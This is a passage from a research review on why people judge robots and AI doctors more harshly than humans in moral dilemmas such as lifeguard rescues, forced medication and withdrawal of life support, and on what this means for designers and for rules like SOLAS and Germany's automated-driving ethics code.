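Risk explains the results least well. A human lifeguard takes about the same risk whichever party they save, so credit for courage should raise their ratings for both rescues. But in the pooled results, humans had no detectable advantage over robots when the lifeguard saved the innocent party. Those ratings may already have been too high to rise much further, but if not, risk cannot explain why robots lose approval mainly for bad decisions.

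The other three suggestions fit that pattern better, because each gives people a reason to excuse a human who does something wrong. But they do not predict which decisions people will consider wrong. Laakasuo and colleagues made the same objection in 2025 to the idea that people hold robots to higher standards because robots seem more capable. The suggestions also do not explain why the android in Study 4a lost no extra approval for saving two drunk motorboaters over an innocent man.

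### The robot's appearance

Robots that look almost human tend to make people uneasy, an effect called the uncanny valley. *Moral Uncanny Valley* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis, 2021) tested whether this unease also affects moral judgments. People rated the choices of human-like robots as less moral than the same choices by humans or machine-like robots. In the University of Helsinki's *The appearance of robots affects our perception of the morality of their decisions*, Laakasuo suggests that people may not know how to react to a humanoid, because it could be an animal, a human or a tool.

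Laakasuo returned to the question in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*. In the first experiment, 624 people saw a photograph of a human or one of four robots, then judged the decisions that person or robot made in dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Participants rated the two creepiest robots lower than the human and a more likeable robot for sacrificing one person to save others, but higher for doing nothing. The statistical evidence was modest (p = .04 and p = .02), and the pattern depended heavily on the second-creepiest robot, which looked mechanical.

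The second experiment replaced the photographs with computer-generated faces, some of them blends of human and robot. Among 221 visitors to a Finnish library, appearance had no significant effect. Laakasuo concludes that the effect may require realistic images and advises caution about both experiments.

Participants in the boat experiments only read about the robot. If artificial faces are not enough to produce the effect, the word "android" probably isn't either. In the 2021 study, human-like robots lost approval whatever they chose, whereas the android lifeguard lost it mainly for the worse choice. Appearance may still add to the penalty, and there were hints of this in Studies 2a and 2b, but it does not explain why the penalty depends on the decision.

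The 2023 paper also casts some doubt on Bigman and Gray's explanation that people are generally averse to moral machines because they think machines lack a full mind. Adjusting for participants' ratings of how much mind each robot seemed to have barely changed the results.

### Forced medication

The group's medical experiments test the suggested causes better, because participants judge different decisions. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues described a patient who refuses to take medicine. A doctor has ordered the nurse, either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it, but the nurse has reason to think the medicine is not absolutely necessary. The nurse either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor and respects the refusal.

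In the first experiment, 135 participants rated the robot 0.97 points lower than the human on a 7-point scale for forcing the medication, but rated the two about equally for respecting the refusal. In three larger experiments, people were also more tolerant of a human forcing medication than of a robot doing so.

Neither nurse is in physical danger, so the asymmetry can occur without a difference in risk. Doubts about competence do not explain it either. In an experiment with 981 people, the researchers described the nurse as either precise and admired by colleagues or constantly making mistakes. The robot's penalty for forcing medication was 0.58 points when both nurses were competent and 0.68 when both were incompetent.

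The penalty also appeared whether the patient was alive or dead the next day, and whether the doctor giving the order was a human or an AI. Participants gave especially high ratings to a robot nurse that disobeyed an AI doctor, so they evidently did not just want robots to follow instructions.

The researchers also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80. Many were so concerned about the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought forced medication would be worse from a human, because a human would know what they were doing. But many said they could at least ask a human nurse for an explanation, while a robot was cold and impossible to negotiate with. Their worry that the robot would have no empathy for them differs from Sundvall and colleagues' suggestion that people feel too little empathy for the robot.

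### Withdrawing life support

The 2025 euthanasia paper reports eight experiments in Finnish, Czech and English, with 5,837 participants in total. In the basic story, a man has been in a coma for five years and will probably never wake up. A human or AI doctor decides whether to turn off his life support.

In the first English-language experiment, participants rated the AI 0.76 points lower than the human for turning off life support (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.04). The gap was 0.52 points in the Czech version. There was no significant difference in either experiment when the doctor kept the patient alive.

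In both experiments, people generally approved more of turning life support off than of keeping it on, yet the AI lost approval for turning it off. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robots lose approval mainly for bad decisions. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that this pattern reverses the nursing result, but later in the same paper they write that their findings support the view that the asymmetry arises from the worse of two decisions.

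They also report a reviewer's suggestion that fits these two experiments better. Turning off life support is irreversible, while keeping it on leaves the patient a chance of waking up. If people trust an AI's judgment less, they may want it to choose the cautious option. The lifeguard has no cautious option, though, because someone drowns either way.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the doctor's competence. When both doctors were competent, the gap for turning off life support shrank to 0.15 points and was no longer significant. But a gap of 0.47 points appeared for keeping life support on, where none had appeared before. Matching competence therefore seems to have moved the gap from one decision to the other.

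The evidence about explainability is weaker still. Participants approved of an AI's decision to turn off life support 0.21 points more when it could easily explain its method, as with a decision tree, than when it could not, as with a neural network. This difference accounted for less than 1% of the variation in approval. The experiment had no human doctor for comparison, so it doesn't show why people prefer humans to machines, though the paper's abstract presents limited explainability as part of the reason.

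Participants rated the robot significantly lower for giving a lethal drug to a conscious patient who asked to die, although the abstract reports that the asymmetry disappeared in such cases of active euthanasia. The difference was nonsignificant only when the doctor removed a respirator at the patient's request (0.29 points, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.70), and that interval includes gaps as large as some of the others in the paper.

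Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered all of these studies but ask readers to treat them as exploratory, because none of their hypotheses held consistently. They add that no existing theory can predict which decisions will produce the asymmetry. Laakasuo has proposed that people lack suitable intuitions about machines because moral judgment evolved for judging other people. That might explain why theories of human morality work badly for robots, but it does not predict that a robot will lose approval for saving one person but not for saving two.

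### Reading the boat story as a violation of autonomy

The group now finds respect for autonomy, meaning a person's control over their own life, the most promising idea. It fits the nursing study well, since forced medication overrides a patient's refusal. The euthanasia paper extends it to the boats, suggesting that the motorboaters exercised their own autonomy when they caused the accident and violated the fisherman's autonomy.

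The boat studies did not test this interpretation. No version varied autonomy separately from blame, and the published analyses include no measure of whether participants thought anyone's autonomy was at stake. Study 5 also poses a problem for it. When strong waves pushed the boats together, nobody had violated anyone's autonomy, but people still objected more when an android, rather than a human, saved one person instead of two.

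### The designer's dilemma

The researchers' practical concern applies whatever the cause. According to the University of Helsinki summary, stricter moral standards could lead to very negative public reactions when a machine makes a decision that people consider wrong, which could slow the adoption of automated decision-making. It is also unclear how many such decisions the public would accept. The concern is plausible, but the experiments measured approval of a single fictional decision, not whether people would refuse to swim at a beach with a robot lifeguard or vote against paying for one.

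A rule to save as many people as possible is fairly easy to program, since the robot mainly needs to count the people it can reach. The rule also matches public opinion when nobody is more to blame than anyone else. But a robot following it will sometimes save the people who caused an accident and leave an innocent person to drown, a choice that respondents in the Finnish web survey rated poorly on average.

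A rule that puts innocent people first would avoid this reaction, but the robot would have to work out who was at fault. Participants know from the boat story that the motorboaters were drunk. A real robot might detect only a collision and three people in the water, and it would have seconds to determine fault, which can take investigators months.

The cause of a crash could matter a great deal, since the survey's preference for the fisherman disappeared when a motor malfunction was to blame. From a distance, a drunk driver and a failed engine could be hard to tell apart. A boat may also carry passengers who had no part in steering it.

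A robot that misjudged fault could blame two innocent people and save the one person who had caused the accident. That choice produced the largest robot penalty in both Study 4a and its Czech replication. A more practical rule might be to save the larger group by default and consider fault only when the evidence is very clear or the groups are the same size. This would still offend people in some cases, but the robot would have to guess who was guilty less often.

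Leaving the final decision to a human may not solve the problem. In three of the euthanasia experiments, one doctor recommended turning off life support and another made the decision. Approval was highest when both were human and lowest when both were machines, and an AI's involvement lowered approval whether it decided or only recommended. A remote operator who approves a rescue robot's suggestion might face some of the same disapproval, although nobody has tested this with the boat story.

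### Maritime law and the German driving rules

Existing rules give designers only partial guidance. The main treaty on safety at sea is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Chapter V, Regulation 33 requires a ship's master who learns that people are in distress, and who can help, to go to their assistance at full speed, regardless of their nationality, status or "the circumstances in which they are found".

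Under this principle, drunk motorboaters have as much right to assistance as a sober fisherman. That conflicts with the view that guilty people deserve less help. Saving the fisherman first may still be compatible with the principle, because the regulation sets no order of rescue when a rescuer cannot reach everyone. The regulation applies to ships' masters, so it would not directly govern a robot lifeguard at a beach.

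Germany's ethics commission on automated driving addressed the designer's problem more directly in its 20 rules, published in 2017. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although the commission accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

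The commission was therefore more open to counting injuries than the public was in the boat story. Its rules do not clearly prohibit favoring the innocent, since steering a boat while drunk is an action, not a personal feature. Its protection for uninvolved people even resembles folk justice. But the fisherman was also in a boat, so he may not count as uninvolved, and the commission mainly considered whom a car might hit, not whom a robot should rescue.

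Rule 8 is a more serious obstacle to automating either preference. Under this rule, a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the particular situation for anyone to standardise it or program it in an ethically unquestionable way. But a robot lifeguard that can reach only one boat still needs some instruction, even if it is just to go to the nearest person.

### Whether public preferences should bind designers

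One argument for making robots follow public preferences is that they will otherwise follow someone else's preferences. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested four language models, all since superseded, on scenarios in which a robot had to decide whom to help first. In one, a hotel robot could evacuate either three wheelchair users or one. The researchers compared the models' 57,600 decisions with preferences from the Moral Machine experiment, a worldwide survey about whom self-driving cars should spare.

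Those preferences vary in strength between countries. Among 117 countries, Japan had the weakest preference for sparing the larger group, while that of the United States was fairly strong. The models often chose the larger group so rigidly that such differences disappeared. They also matched local preferences much less closely in Chinese and Japanese than in Western languages. A robot using one of these models would impose the same priorities everywhere, even though no one had chosen them for the people it served.

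But Ng and Kasneci use public preferences only to describe what people want, and they recommend audits alongside protections for individual rights. Those protections matter because all the countries ranked in their benchmark had some preference for sparing people of higher social status. A robot that followed this preference could help a chief executive before a homeless patient, one of the choices in the audit. All the countries also had a preference for sparing the young, which the German rules forbid acting on.

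Designers would also have to decide which public preferences to follow. Chen and Xie distinguish between people's views on how a human should act, how a machine should act, and how engineers should program the machine. In their mine experiment, 65.3% of participants thought engineers should program the robot to divert the train. When the story did not mention programmers, the share who thought the robot should divert it was 13.4 points higher. Chen and Xie suggest that people may accept diverting the train as a tragic exception but resist making it a standing policy, or may object to delegating the decision to a machine at all.

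Their paper also discusses a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff, which found a different split in what people expect of humans and machines. When resources were scarce, people were more likely to want fairness put ahead of the greatest total benefit if an AI was deciding than if a human was. That finding would support giving machines their own moral rules, at least for some decisions.

The boat studies give much less support for separate rules, since people mostly wanted the same rescue from a robot lifeguard as from a human one. A designer who wanted to follow public opinion could therefore start with what people expect of a human lifeguard, but should be prepared for more complaints when the robot gets it wrong. However, the participants judged a rescue that had already happened. Nobody asked them how engineers should program the robot in advance, which is the decision a designer faces.
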